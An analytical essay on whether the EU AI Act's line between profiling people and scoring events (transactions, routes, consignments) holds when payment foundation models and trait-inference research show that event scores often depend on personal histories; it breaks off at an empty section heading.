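# Profiling people and scoring events: does the legal line hold when models learn personal traits from transactions, places and routes?

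## Where does the law separate profiling a person from scoring an event?

A customs service deciding which lorries to open can use an AI system to score the driver or the trip. If the system uses the driver's nationality, debts, home address and car to rate him as a likely smuggler, it is doing person-level scoring, which gives a named or identifiable person a number for how likely he is to do something. If it rates the trip using the lorry's route, declared cargo and intended border crossing, it is doing event-level scoring, which gives a transaction, place, journey or consignment a number for how likely it is to involve wrongdoing.

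European Union law treats profiling a person and scoring an event very differently. The AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024, bans some systems that rate the driver and includes a passage meant to reassure people who build systems that rate the trip. This assumes that a trip can be scored without scoring the person who makes it, which is less obvious once a model has learned from thousands of earlier trips who tends to make which ones. Whether the distinction holds depends first on where the Act draws the line. It draws one line for the ban and another for "high-risk" systems, which it permits but regulates heavily.

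### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Both lines use the word profiling, and the AI Act takes its meaning from Article 4(4) of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation. Profiling there means automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate certain personal aspects of a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. The definition lists health, economic situation, performance at work, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location and movements among these aspects. The directive on police data has an identical definition, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). A profile can therefore cover where a person drives, so a route is not automatically impersonal.

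Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act contains the ban. It applies only where three conditions hold together:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offence.
3. The assessment rests solely on profiling that person, on assessing his or her personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

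The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The facts must come first, then a person's judgement, then the software. The European Commission gives the example of two people whom the police suspect of planning an armed robbery, based on verifiable conversations in dark-web groups about buying weapons. Investigators may then use software that combines crime-map data with number-plate sightings of the suspects' own vehicles. Using the same software on every car owner in the city would lack that factual basis.

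The ban also depends on when the offence takes place. The Commission reads it as covering offences that have not yet been committed and offences that may be under way, including attempts and preparation. A driver with drugs in his trailer is already committing an offence, so a score for how likely he is to be carrying them would meet this timing condition.

The legislators explained the ban in *Recital 42* of the AI Act, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation. Under the presumption of innocence, they argue, people should answer for "their actual behaviour", and never for behaviour that an AI system predicts from their profile alone. Such a profile might include type of car, level of debt, number of children, nationality, place of birth and place of residence. A person can choose some of these and not others, but all of them would be true of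 him whether or not he ever smuggled anything. An earlier EU directive on the presumption of innocence protects people only once they become suspects or accused. The AI Act's ban applies before anyone has opened an investigation.

The same recital excludes from the ban "risk analytics" that are not based on profiling individuals or on their traits. Its two examples are a system that estimates the likelihood of financial fraud by undertakings (businesses) from suspicious transactions, and a customs tool that predicts where narcotics or illicit goods are, for instance from known trafficking routes.

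The two lists treat place of residence and type of car as personal traits, but not the location of narcotics or a trafficking route. Yet an address can describe a person or a place, depending on which the system rates, and both ratings can draw on the same file. The legislators must therefore have sorted data by its use rather than its kind.

The legal line depends on both what a score is about and what it is based on. Article 5(1)(d) applies only to scores of a person's risk of offending, while the recital's assurance covers only scores that are not based on a profile of individuals. The two tests match for most systems, but they can give different answers. A system might rate a lorry trip at 0.9 because the driver's name, home town and car resemble those of past smugglers. The second condition of the ban seems not to be met, because the output is a number for a trip. The recital's assurance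 does not cover the system either, because the score is based on a profile.

One phrase in the recital gives some support for a ban. The legislators wanted to prohibit assessments that predict "the occurrence of an actual or potential criminal offence" solely from profiling, which covers more than predicting that a given person will offend. But the same sentence refers to assessments carried out "with regard to natural persons", and a recital cannot add to the text of an article. A court could therefore rule either way on a model that has learned about the people behind the events it scores.

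### How the Commission reads the ban

Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, the 2025 guidelines are the fullest official interpretation, and on several points their interpretation depends on what a system does rather than what it is called.

Police can use old cases to describe the typical smuggler without assessing any specific person. Once an AI system applies that description to an individual, the European Commission considers it profiling, and the ban may apply. This is true whether the system processes one person or a group at the same time.

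The word "solely" could let a provider add one harmless feature (an input variable) to a profile, say the time of day, and argue that the score no longer rests on the profile alone. To prevent this, the Commission says any other element has to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and it has in mind especially objective and verifiable facts that somebody established beforehand. That test is sensible for a system with six inputs but harder to apply to one with several hundred, some of which matter only in combination.

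One system that the Commission expects to fall under the ban is a predictive tool that a national tax authority runs on all tax returns to find possible criminal tax offences. Filing a return is close to an event, and the tool selects returns for a second look. The Commission nevertheless treats the tool as profiling the taxpayers, because it uses double nationality, place of birth, number of children and "opaque variables", above all inferred information, which the Commission considers non-objective and hard to verify. In another example, a police tool raises a child's risk score because a sibling or friend has a high one. If inferred variables and links to other people both count towards a profile, many machine-learned models contain the material for one, whatever they score.

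For banks, the ban depends instead on why the bank runs the model. The ban extends beyond the police, because authorities could otherwise avoid it by outsourcing. It can cover a private firm that is legally required to assess the risk of people committing particular crimes, and the Commission gives the example of a bank with anti-money-laundering duties. Such a bank avoids the ban by following the money-laundering rules, which means using only the data they specify and having a person check the predictions. A bank that profiles customers to protect its own finances is outside the ban, as long as it does not set out to assess the risk of a customer committing a specific criminal offence. If the scores also happen to bear on crime, the Commission regards that as "accidental and secondary".

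The bank stays outside the ban because of its motive, whether it scores payments or rates every customer by name. A company working for the police does not have this latitude. If a force asks it to mine bank transactions, communications and location data to predict who might be trafficking human beings, the Commission thinks the ban could apply, even though much of that data is about events.

Crime maps are the clearest case of event-level scoring in the guidelines. A system rates a city's districts for burglary or knife crime, mostly from past crime rates, and the police send patrols accordingly. Because such a system in principle assesses no specific individual, the Commission puts it outside the ban, along with microphones that locate gunshots and customs tools that predict where narcotics are. The Commission admits that the difference between scoring places and profiling people may not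 always be evident. Once a system uses a place's score to profile a person, for example because he lives there, the Commission considers the system person-based, and Article 5(1)(d) in principle covers it. Coverage therefore depends on whether the software makes that link. An officer who stops a man because the map shows his street in red makes much the same inference himself, and a law about AI systems does little to regulate that.

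The Commission exempts two customs tools for different reasons. The tool that works from trafficking routes is exempt because it concerns places. The system that scores consignments uses the nature and value of the goods, the container number, the means of transport and the past compliance of similar goods from the same origin. In certain cases it may also use the importer's earlier irregularities, ties to criminal organisations or record of drug trafficking. The Commission puts this system outside the ban on the ground that any prediction about a natural person's involvement does not rest solely on profiling and that a human reviews the result. A score for a container may therefore include a prediction about a person, and it stays outside the ban because of the facts about the goods and the importer's past, together with the review.

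The ban has two further limits unrelated to events. It protects only natural persons, so a tax or customs authority may score companies on their risk of criminal fraud. For example, customs may rate the haulage company that owns the lorry as a likely smuggler. If the driver is a sole trader who owns the lorry, the Commission thinks the ban may apply, since the system then profiles a specific human being. The ban also covers only criminal offences, so a public authority may predict petty traffic offences or irregularities in tax and procurement, even if the checks that follow could turn up evidence of a crime. National law does not settle which offences are criminal, because EU courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

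### Profiling and high-risk status

The second line separates high-risk systems from other lawful ones. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses in eight areas, including law enforcement and border control, and a system is high-risk if its provider (its developer or seller) intends it for a listed use. Article 6(3) exempts a system whose role is minor, meaning that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has finished, checks for deviations from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for someone else's assessment. But a listed system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk, however small its part in the decision.

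This rule omits the word "solely", so even a little profiling among many other facts is enough to trigger it. That makes it much stricter than the ban in this respect, but it is looser in that it applies only to systems that Annex III already lists. A system off the list can profile people extensively without becoming high-risk under this rule.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, cover both points in detail. Businesses had until 23 July to ask for changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's note which also warned that the Article 6(3) exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The Commission said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor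 Secure Privacy (2026). No final version had appeared by early December, so the draft's classifications may still change. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

Under the Commission's draft, profiling requires automated processing, personal data and the objective of evaluating personal aspects of somebody. An AI system always meets the first condition, and a model that scores payments or journeys will often meet the second, but it can fail to meet the third. If nobody uses the personal data to evaluate personal characteristics, there is no profiling, and merely sorting people by age, sex or height need not count either. The objective depends in the first place on what the provider writes in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation, though the Commission says a disclaimer will not help a provider whose marketing promotes high-risk uses. This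 approach is a reasonable guard against dishonest providers, but it fits badly with a model that has learned its customers' traits unintentionally, because the model evaluates people without anybody having that objective.

Another rule in the draft makes it harder to hide profiling by splitting it across systems. When several AI systems together serve a listed use and materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system. A provider could not have one module rate the driver, pass the rating to a second module that rates the trip, and present only the second for classification.

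The Commission has also put its law-enforcement examples on its AI Act help site. They sort the common kinds of event-level scoring like this:

| System | Classification in the draft | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of suspicious transaction patterns | Not high-risk, even if it allows links from a transaction to personal profiles | Adding personal data that make individual profiles possible, and assessing those characteristics |
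| Crime maps that score neighbourhoods | Not high-risk | Profiling individuals, or predicting that specific people will offend there |
| Number-plate readers | Not high-risk, because they look for vehicles | No trigger named, but a warning that later use of the data could reconstruct people's travel patterns |
| Analysis of cargo and consignments | Not high-risk | Use by customs to detect crimes, if the use is also one that Annex III lists |

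The entry on transactions is the weakest. The Commission has in mind systems that use amounts, frequencies, intervals and geographic routing, and it sees borderline cases when names or account numbers are included. But frequency is usually measured across payments on one account, and transaction models commonly compute their inputs from the account's history, so the borderline case seems to be the normal one. The remaining test is whether the system assesses "personal characteristics", and the GDPR's list of personal aspects includes behaviour and economic situation, the two things a payment history shows best.

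All of that concerns systems for the police. In the Commission's view, an accounting firm that runs money-laundering detection to meet its own legal duties does not act on behalf of law enforcement, so its system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement part of Annex III. Financial intelligence units, the public bodies that analyse reports of suspicious payments, also fall outside that part when their task is administrative. A bank that monitors transactions to meet its own duties would presumably be treated like the accounting firm. Under the 2025 guidelines, its monitoring also escapes the ban if the bank follows the money-laundering rules. Neither exemption depends on whether the model profiles customers.

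The reasoning on maps is more solid, within its limits. The Commission describes a police system that uses intelligence reports, recent incidents and political developments to set a terrorism threat level for a district of government buildings. The level applies to everyone present and singles nobody out. On this account, analysing groups without personal data is not profiling, and profiling begins when somebody applies the result to individuals.

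Recital 42 lists the type of car a person drives as a personal trait, yet the Commission describes number-plate readers as "vehicle-focused, not person-focused". A number plate reveals more about a person than the type of car does, because it identifies one vehicle and usually leads to its keeper. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a reader that only finds a car makes no prediction about a person. But the Commission's description would apply equally well to a database of every trip a person has made.

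On consignments, the draft repeats the 2025 argument that a system may use the importer's criminal record because its prediction does not rest solely on profiling. That argument applies to the ban but not to high-risk status, for which any profiling is enough. A system that weighs a sole trader's convictions when it decides whether to open his goods is hard to describe as anything other than profiling. It can therefore stay off the high-risk list only on the Commission's other ground, that customs officers who check consignments normally act as administrators and not as law enforcers. That ground does not apply when they use the system to detect smuggling as a crime.

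The system that rates only the lorry's route does not have this problem. The draft leaves tools that look for anomalies in shipping routes, transport patterns and declared cargo to find trafficked goods unclassified, even when the police use them, because they do not "seek" to profile a natural person or predict that he will offend. The word "seek" again emphasises purpose.

### Duties and dates

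The ban on predicting crime from a profile has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Council and the Parliament amended the Act that year, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules are now due to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. At the time of that update, one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published and the rest were still in development.

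The legal consequences for a system that rates the driver depend on what else it uses. A system that works only from his nationality, debts, address and car has been illegal for almost two years. One that supports officers who already have objective facts against him is lawful, and from December 2027 it will be high-risk. The police will then have to put trained people in charge of it, with the authority to overrule it and some awareness of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that certain users of high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start. The Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's draft, systems already in use before the rules start come under them only after significant design changes,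 but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Neither set of rules imposes duties on a system that rates the trip, but the system may still be unlawful. The European Commission points out that data protection law, criminal procedure and police law continue to apply. Protection against systems that score routes and transactions has to come mainly from these older laws. The directive on police data prohibits profiling that results in direct or indirect discrimination, but that prohibition depends on the same definition of profiling.

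## What does a model that scores a transaction compute?

When a customer pays by card, the payment company has a fraction of a second to decide whether to approve the payment. A model gives the payment a score, usually an estimate of how likely it is to be fraudulent, and other software turns that score into a decision. The score applies to one payment, but in current systems most of the information behind it is about what the same customer, card and device did earlier.

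### The inputs to one score

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe what happens to a single card payment at Ant International, a payments company that serves merchants in Asia and elsewhere:

1. The payment arrives with its own fields, such as the amount, the time and the merchant.
2. The system adds engineered features, which are statistics that people designed because they help to catch fraud. The classic ones are velocity features, for example how many payments the card made in the past hour. Totals and averages over the account's past also belong here.
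3. It retrieves the earlier payments of the user, the card and the device, which takes 50 to 60 milliseconds.
4. It looks up an embedding of the user, a list of numbers that here summarises the user's account profile and links to other users. Ant computes these embeddings in advance from a network of users that it builds out of their transactions.
5. A neural network condenses each of the three histories into a further embedding, combines them with the other inputs and outputs a score.
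6. Separate software weighs the score against the current rules and a budget, because Ant intervenes in only 0.5% of payments.

Ant allows 250 milliseconds for all of this.

The event e consists of the fields of the payment itself, and the history h is everything on file about the payer: earlier payments, statistics computed from them, profile data and links to other accounts. A model computes a score s(e) if it uses only the event, or s(e, h) if it also uses the history. Because h includes links to other accounts, it can contain facts about people other than the payer.

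Han and colleagues tested the model with every combination of inputs to find out how much each one matters. Their main measure was average precision, which is high when fraudulent payments rank near the top. The full model reached 3.89%, compared with 1.06% without the three payment histories and 0.81% with only the payment's own fields and the engineered features. These figures are low because fraud is rare. The gap is easier to see in the share of all fraud that falls within the highest-scoring 0.5% of payments. That share was 10% for the full model and 0.33% for the version without histories or links, which is no better than the 0.5% that picking payments at random would catch on average. Results varied a lot between runs (the 10% figure has a standard deviation of about three percentage points), but far too little to account for the gap.

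Researchers at Visa found a smaller effect. *TransactionGPT* (2025) compares several models with the one Visa had in production, using an undisclosed measure of how well each detects anomalous payments. A model that read one payment at a time beat the production model by 7.7%. One model that read a sequence of payments beat it by 7.3%, and the best sequence model by 22.5%. But the one-payment model also received about 400 engineered features, which Visa does not describe, and sequence models without those features did roughly 90% worse than production. If some of the features are totals over the account's past, as such features often are, then the one-payment model also used the history in condensed form. So a model that reads a single row of data may still compute s(e, h) rather than s(e).

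### One transfer and two customers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. At 23:40 somebody sends 900 euros from a current account to a new payee, one that the account has never paid before. The base rate of fraud, meaning how common it is among everything the bank scores, is 0.1%, or one transfer in 1,000. Suppose that 14% of fraudulent transfers look like this one, and only 2% of honest ones do. The pattern is then seven times as common among frauds, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by seven:

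odds of fraud = (1/999) × (14% / 2%) = 7/999, so s(e) is about 0.7%.

A model can also use each customer's history. Ada works night shifts and buys second-hand furniture from strangers, and one in fifteen of her own transfers looks like this one. Ben pays his rent, his phone bill and his sister, always before dinner, and only one in 600 of his own transfers looks like this one. If thieves are equally likely to get into either account and behave the same way once inside, the 14% does not change.

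| | Honest transfers that look like this one | How much more common the pattern is among frauds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 2% | 7 times | 0.7% |
| Ada | 6.7% | 2.1 times | 0.2% |
| Ben | 0.17% | 84 times | 8% |

The same transfer scores about forty times as high from Ben's account as from Ada's.

The event-only score s(e) is the mean of s(e, h) across everyone who makes that kind of payment, weighted by how often each person makes it. If every customer were either an Ada or a Ben, about 94% of these transfers would come from Adas and 6% from Bens, and 0.94 × 0.2% + 0.06 × 8% gives roughly 0.7% again. A bank that leaves out the history still assumes something about the sender, namely that they are typical of the people who make such payments.

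The comparison also works as a test that needs no access to the model's internals. In this swap test, we keep the event fixed, change whose event it is, and see whether the score changes. A score of the form s(e) cannot change, but a score that uses the person's history can, as it does here from 0.2% to 8%.

The test needs care because some features that seem to describe the event may depend on the customer's history. The bank can only tell whether a payee is new by looking through the sender's past payments, so even the 0.7% depends on one fact about the account. A strict swap keeps the amount, the clock time and the payee's account number fixed, and recalculates for each customer whether the payee is new.

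The swap test also cannot show why a score depends on the person. The model may be using a detailed picture of how somebody lives, or only a small fact, such as whether the customer has paid this shop before.

### Payment foundation models

Banks have usually built a separate model for each task, using features their engineers designed by hand. Several payment companies are now moving to foundation models. They train one large model on a huge number of payments, mostly without fraud labels, and then adapt it to fraud detection, lending or marketing.

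The training resembles that of a language model, with payments in place of words. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained for Visa on about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders. The payments were sorted by card and date, and the model learned to predict each card's next payment, including the merchant, the city and the amount. Its first guess at the next merchant is right 14% of the time, on a network with more than 150 million merchants. The model takes in up to 512 past payments, which for most cardholders covers over two years.

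In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) at the digital bank Revolut trained a model to fill in hidden parts of customers' records, using 24 billion events from 26 million users. The events include payments, trades, activity in the app and messages from the bank. The model also receives a profile of each customer, with items such as subscription plan, balance band and region.

Ant gives its model the first part of an account's history and trains it to pick out what the same account did next from candidates with similar levels of activity. Since activity alone will not separate the candidates, the model has to learn finer differences in how customers behave. The fraud-prevention company Sardine also withheld the fraud labels so that its model would learn what ordinary spending looks like for a given person. For each transaction, Sardine's model produces an embedding of everything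 the customer has done so far and a "surprise" score for how unexpected the new payment is.

The embedding therefore usually summarises a person, or at least a card. For the Latin American bank Nubank, *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) defines each member as a sequence of transactions and represents that member by the embedding at the end of the sequence. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, trained its model on tens of billions of transactions. Its model puts more weight on context around the payment. It combines each payment with recent activity of the buyer, the card, the device and the merchant, according to *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Stripe's Emily Sands.

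| Model | Training data | What it summarises | Gain over the company's earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues (Ant) | Ant's own payment data | The histories of a user, a card and a device, and the user's links | Losses 38% lower in a live test |
| Ostroukhov and colleagues (Revolut) | 24 billion events, 26 million users | One customer's record | 65% more external fraud caught, with 17% higher precision |
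| Yeh and colleagues (Visa) | 6 billion payments, 30 million cardholders | One card's payments so far | 111% better at detecting abnormal payments |
| *TransactionGPT* (Visa) | 100 million sequences of eight payments, in its main test | One payment in the context of the account's recent ones | 22.5% better at detecting anomalous payments |
| Braithwaite and colleagues (Nubank) | About 500 billion tokens | One customer | 1.25% better at ranking who will default on credit |
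| The Cognitive Revolution (Stripe) | Tens of billions of payments | One payment with its buyer, card, device and merchant | Detection of card testing up from 59% to 97% |

Card testing means trying stolen card numbers to see which still work. The gains cannot be compared across companies, because each chose its own measure and Visa does not disclose its measures. Ant's result is the most informative, because the company randomly assigned live payments to the new model or to older ones from June to October 2026 and counted the money it lost.

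Companies also use these summaries for purposes other than fraud detection. Revolut adapts a single model to estimate the chance of fraud, the chance that a customer will default within a year and the chance that the customer will be profitable for the bank. Nubank built its model for credit risk and reports that the same design also improved income prediction. Visa's embeddings improve its shopping recommendations. The AI Act lists evaluating a natural person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A bank could therefore feed the same customer summary into two small adaptations, one for credit scoring and one for fraud detection, and only the first would be high-risk.

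### Frequencies and intervals need an account

The European Commission's draft list of transaction data covers amounts, routes, frequencies and intervals, and account numbers might be added. A single payment has an amount and a route, but frequencies and intervals describe a series, and somebody has to decide which payments are in it. One of the inputs to *TransactionGPT* is the time since the previous transaction on the same account. NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models* promotes such models with the example of a midnight payment that is the fourth in ten minutes, on an unfamiliar device, in a city where the customer has never paid before. "Fourth in ten minutes" is a frequency, and like the unfamiliar device and the new city, it has meaning only in relation to one customer.

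A bank's ledger would still show amounts and routes without account numbers, but the system needs those numbers to compute how often someone pays and how long they wait between payments. It uses the account number to collect the right rows, computes the frequency and can then discard the number, so the model may never receive it. The Commission therefore treats the account number as optional, even though the system needs it to compute half the items on the supposedly impersonal list.

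Replacing account numbers with random codes does not stop a model from using a person's history. Ostroukhov and colleagues describe their training data as anonymised and free of personally identifiable information, but each record is still one user's history. A random code links Ben's payments as well as his account number would, so his transfer still scores 8%. A bank that can match the code to the customer also continues to hold personal data.

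The Commission's list is coherent if it had in mind series that belong to something other than a payer, such as the payments per minute at one online shop or the daily transfers between two countries. A burst of tiny payments at one shop may be enough to reveal card testing without anybody's spending history. On this reading, the Commission only needs to specify what the frequency belongs to. But money-laundering monitoring, the Commission's own example, usually looks for patterns within accounts, such as large sums that arrive in small pieces. The frequency of payments in Ben's account describes Ben, though the problem is smaller for a company's account because no natural person is involved.

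### Intruders and account holders

The best defence of using a customer's payment history is that it often describes somebody whom nobody suspects. When a thief uses a stolen card, the history is the victim's. Ben's 8% score is high because the transfer does not look like something he would do, so the suspicion falls on an unknown intruder rather than on him. The main target in Yeh and colleagues' model is a flag for whether a payment fits the user's normal behaviour. Ben would probably be annoyed if somebody emptied his account and his bank had not checked the transfers against the two years of his payments it held.

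The defence can be put more exactly. For stolen-card fraud, the evidence in a payment comes down to a ratio:

P(e | thief) / P(e | customer with history h)

The history appears only in the lower half, where it describes the innocent explanation. A thief who knows nothing about Ben behaves the same way whatever Ben's habits are. For money laundering the ratio is different:

P(e, h | launderer) / P(e, h | honest customer)

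Suppose instead that the 900 euros leaves an account that opened two months ago, takes in small sums from many strangers and passes them on within hours. A laundering monitor might also return 8%, but here the number is the estimated chance that the account holder is moving criminal money. The history is now in both halves, because the person who built it up is the suspect.

In the swap test, the score changes with the person in both cases, so we also need to ask who committed the crime if the score is right. A ban on predicting that a person will offend has little to do with Ben's stolen login but is much more relevant to the laundering monitor, even though the two systems may use the same inputs and the same embedding.

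Scoring models also differ in whether they use connections between customers. On a money-laundering task at Revolut, Ostroukhov and colleagues' model did 47.1% worse than the bank's existing system on a measure that favours accurate alerts. They attribute this partly to their model processing each customer's history in isolation, while the existing system uses these connections. The comparison put their model at some disadvantage, because they only trained a simple model on its finished embeddings, without the fuller adaptation they used for fraud. But their explanation is plausible, since laundering takes several accounts. When a system uses connections between customers, how suspicious one customer looks can depend on what the people he pays have done.

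The defence is weaker in practice than in the formula, because a payment system holds several histories, which can describe different people. Han and colleagues trace one fraudster who, after a rejection, changed the card but kept the device and IP address. After a second rejection, the fraudster changed the card and device but kept the address, and the third attempt went through two minutes after the first. The device's history belongs to the thief, while the cards' histories plausibly belong to victims. They also describe account nurturing, in which somebody builds up months of routine-looking activity in order to misuse the account later, so the reassuring history is part of the fraud. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes the company's predictions as expanding from stolen cards and card testing to abusive sign-ups, where the customer is the suspect.

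When Ostroukhov and colleagues added customer profiles to the event data in a small version of their model, precision on external fraud (banks' usual label for fraud by outsiders) rose by 47% and recall, the share of fraud caught, by 86%. It is not obvious why a customer's subscription plan or balance should help to detect fraud. Perhaps what counts as unusual differs between kinds of customer. Or perhaps fraudsters prefer certain victims, in which case the score partly measures how likely a person is to be defrauded. That would still be an evaluation of the person, though as a likely victim rather than a criminal. The European Commission's draft lists systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk when the police use them, which would not include a bank protecting its own customers.

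### From scored payments to ranked people

Nobody has to build a person-level model to get a person-level score. A bank that stores the score of every payment can average them by account:

customer's score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A single database query can average each customer's transaction scores and sort the results, which gives the bank a ranking of its customers. In a money-laundering monitor, this ranks customers roughly by how suspicious they are. An account's history affects all of its scores, so a suspicious history raises every one. If it raises the odds tenfold on every payment, the customer's average score rises from about 0.1% to about 1%, and he moves up the ranking whatever he buys next.

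Sometimes even the averaging is unnecessary. In Revolut's tests, the models typically scored a customer's profile at a given moment. When that moment is just before a payment, a score for the payment is hard to distinguish from a score for the customer.

In the illustrative example, the model that ignores history gives Ada a higher average score than Ben, although they are equally likely to have a thief in their account. If the bank averages their history-based scores over many transfers, both come out at about 0.1%, because the history corrects for their habits. The event-only model scores a late transfer to a new payee at 0.7%, whoever sends it, and any other transfer at about 0.09%. Ada sends the late kind once in fifteen transfers and Ben once in 600, so her event-only scores average 0.13% and his average 0.09%. This model passes a strict swap test on every single transfer, provided the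 payee is new to both of them. But a bank that called customers in order of average score would still call Ada before Ben, because she works nights and buys furniture from strangers.

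## Which personal traits can be recovered from transactions, locations and routes?

Ada never told her bank that she works nights, but anyone who read her statement could guess it. The claim that a scoring model has learned something like this about her can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The data permit the inference. Somebody who has her payments could work out the trait.
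2. The embedding records the trait. A simple calculation on the model's embedding of her payments recovers it.
3. The score depends on the trait. If the trait changed and the event stayed the same, the score would change.

A bank's records might reveal Ada's age even if its model retains no information about it, and the model might retain that information without using it in its fraud score.

### Singling out and naming

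Companies often describe payment and location data as anonymous once they have replaced names with codes. Researchers test this by measuring unicity, the share of people in a dataset whose record is the only one that matches a few known facts. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, measured it on three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. Each payment record listed the shop, the day, the price and a code for the cardholder. Knowing the shop and day of four payments was enough to single out 90% of the cardholders.

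Blurring the data gave only limited protection. When the researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350 and days into blocks of 15, and used only rough prices, four points singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten points singled out more than 80%. Women were somewhat easier to single out than men, and people with high incomes were somewhat easier to single out than people with low incomes.

In 2013 de Montjoye and other colleagues had reported a similar result for mobile phones, where four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of 1.5 million users. Critics objected that such datasets were small, and one of them estimated that four points would single out only 1% of roughly 20 million people. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the critic's method on data where they knew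 the answer. Two points singled out 86% of a sample of 200,000 people. From that sample, the method predicted 30% for a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. With their own model, they estimate that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, though the minimum they could prove is 22%.

Once a record has been singled out, putting a name to it used to take a skilled analyst hours, but AI agents have made this cheap. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each one's real home and workplace. AI agents located the two clusters, looked up the addresses, and searched directories, company websites and social media. They named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, at an average cost of $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. In 2007, a researcher who looked up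 drivers' home addresses in an online phone directory could name only about 5% of them. The simulated traces may have made the task easier than real ones would, and half of the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, where an address is nearly enough to identify someone.

A bank that scores its own customers doesn't need to identify them from their data, since it already holds their names. The results matter more for databases of journeys, such as number-plate reader records, whose operators might argue that they hold data about vehicles or places rather than people. All of these studies show only that it is possible to infer a person's identity from the data, rather than a trait.

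### What spending and movement reveal

Babaev, Kireev and colleagues at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, tested how well payments predict a customer's age group and sex (*Event sequence metric learning*, 2020). They had age labels for 30,000 customers and sex labels for 8,400. They first trained a standard classifier on nearly 1,000 hand-designed features, such as average spending at hotels, and it put 63% of customers in the right one of four age groups. The groups are about equal in size, according to *Uniting contrastive and generative learning for event sequences models* (2024), so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. For sex, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man.

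Movement reveals less, at least over a short period. Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, linked a week of phone locations from 5,000 residents of Shenzhen to records of their age, sex, occupation and income. A classifier using 18 features, such as how far people ranged and how regular their days were, predicted moderately well who earned more than the median, but did little better than guessing on age, sex and occupation. The income result needs some caution because the labels came from a data operator. If the operator had estimated income partly from where people live, the classifier was partly recovering that estimate.

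Personality is even harder to infer. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire combined two million spending records with survey answers from 2,193 account holders. Their predictions of the Big Five, the five broad traits used in most personality research, correlated with the survey scores at 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's scores. In *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues gave a model richer features of 1,306 bank customers' spending, including how varied it was and how much it came in bursts, and still found the task hard.

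| Trait | Data | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Payments (Babaev and colleagues) | AUC 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Age, in four groups | Payments (Babaev and colleagues) | 63% right | 25% |
| Income above the median | A week of locations (Wang and colleagues) | AUC 0.708 | 0.5 |
| Sex | A week of locations (Wang and colleagues) | AUC 0.559 | 0.5 |
| Aged 40 or over | A week of locations (Wang and colleagues) | AUC 0.555 | 0.5 |
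| White-collar job | A week of locations (Wang and colleagues) | AUC 0.545 | 0.5 |
| Big Five personality | Payments (Gladstone and colleagues) | Correlation 0.15 | 0 |

The rows come from different countries and populations, so small differences between them mean nothing. The gap between 0.875 and 0.559 for sex is large, and it is plausible because many shops sell mainly to women or mainly to men, while few bus stops serve mainly one sex. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) describes the links between travel and traits such as sex or income as often weak, noisy and dependent on context. These figures are not an upper limit, since a longer record or a better model might predict traits more accurately than 18 summary features from one week.

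All of these classifiers needed thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew. Large language models may remove that requirement. In *HiCoTraj* (2025), a language model infers income from a person's movements without training on the task. It rates indicators such as the affluence of the neighbourhoods, the price of the leisure venues and how the person commutes, then picks one of six income brackets.

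*From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system that labels purchases this way and is already running at a major Japanese bank. A language model looks at each pattern of transactions, without linking it to a customer, and lists the attributes that a person with that pattern probably has, with a likelihood for each. Nobody has profiled an individual at that stage. But the bank can attach the attributes to a customer as soon as her payments match the pattern, so the work of profiling is mostly done before the system considers her payments.

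### Overlearning and probes

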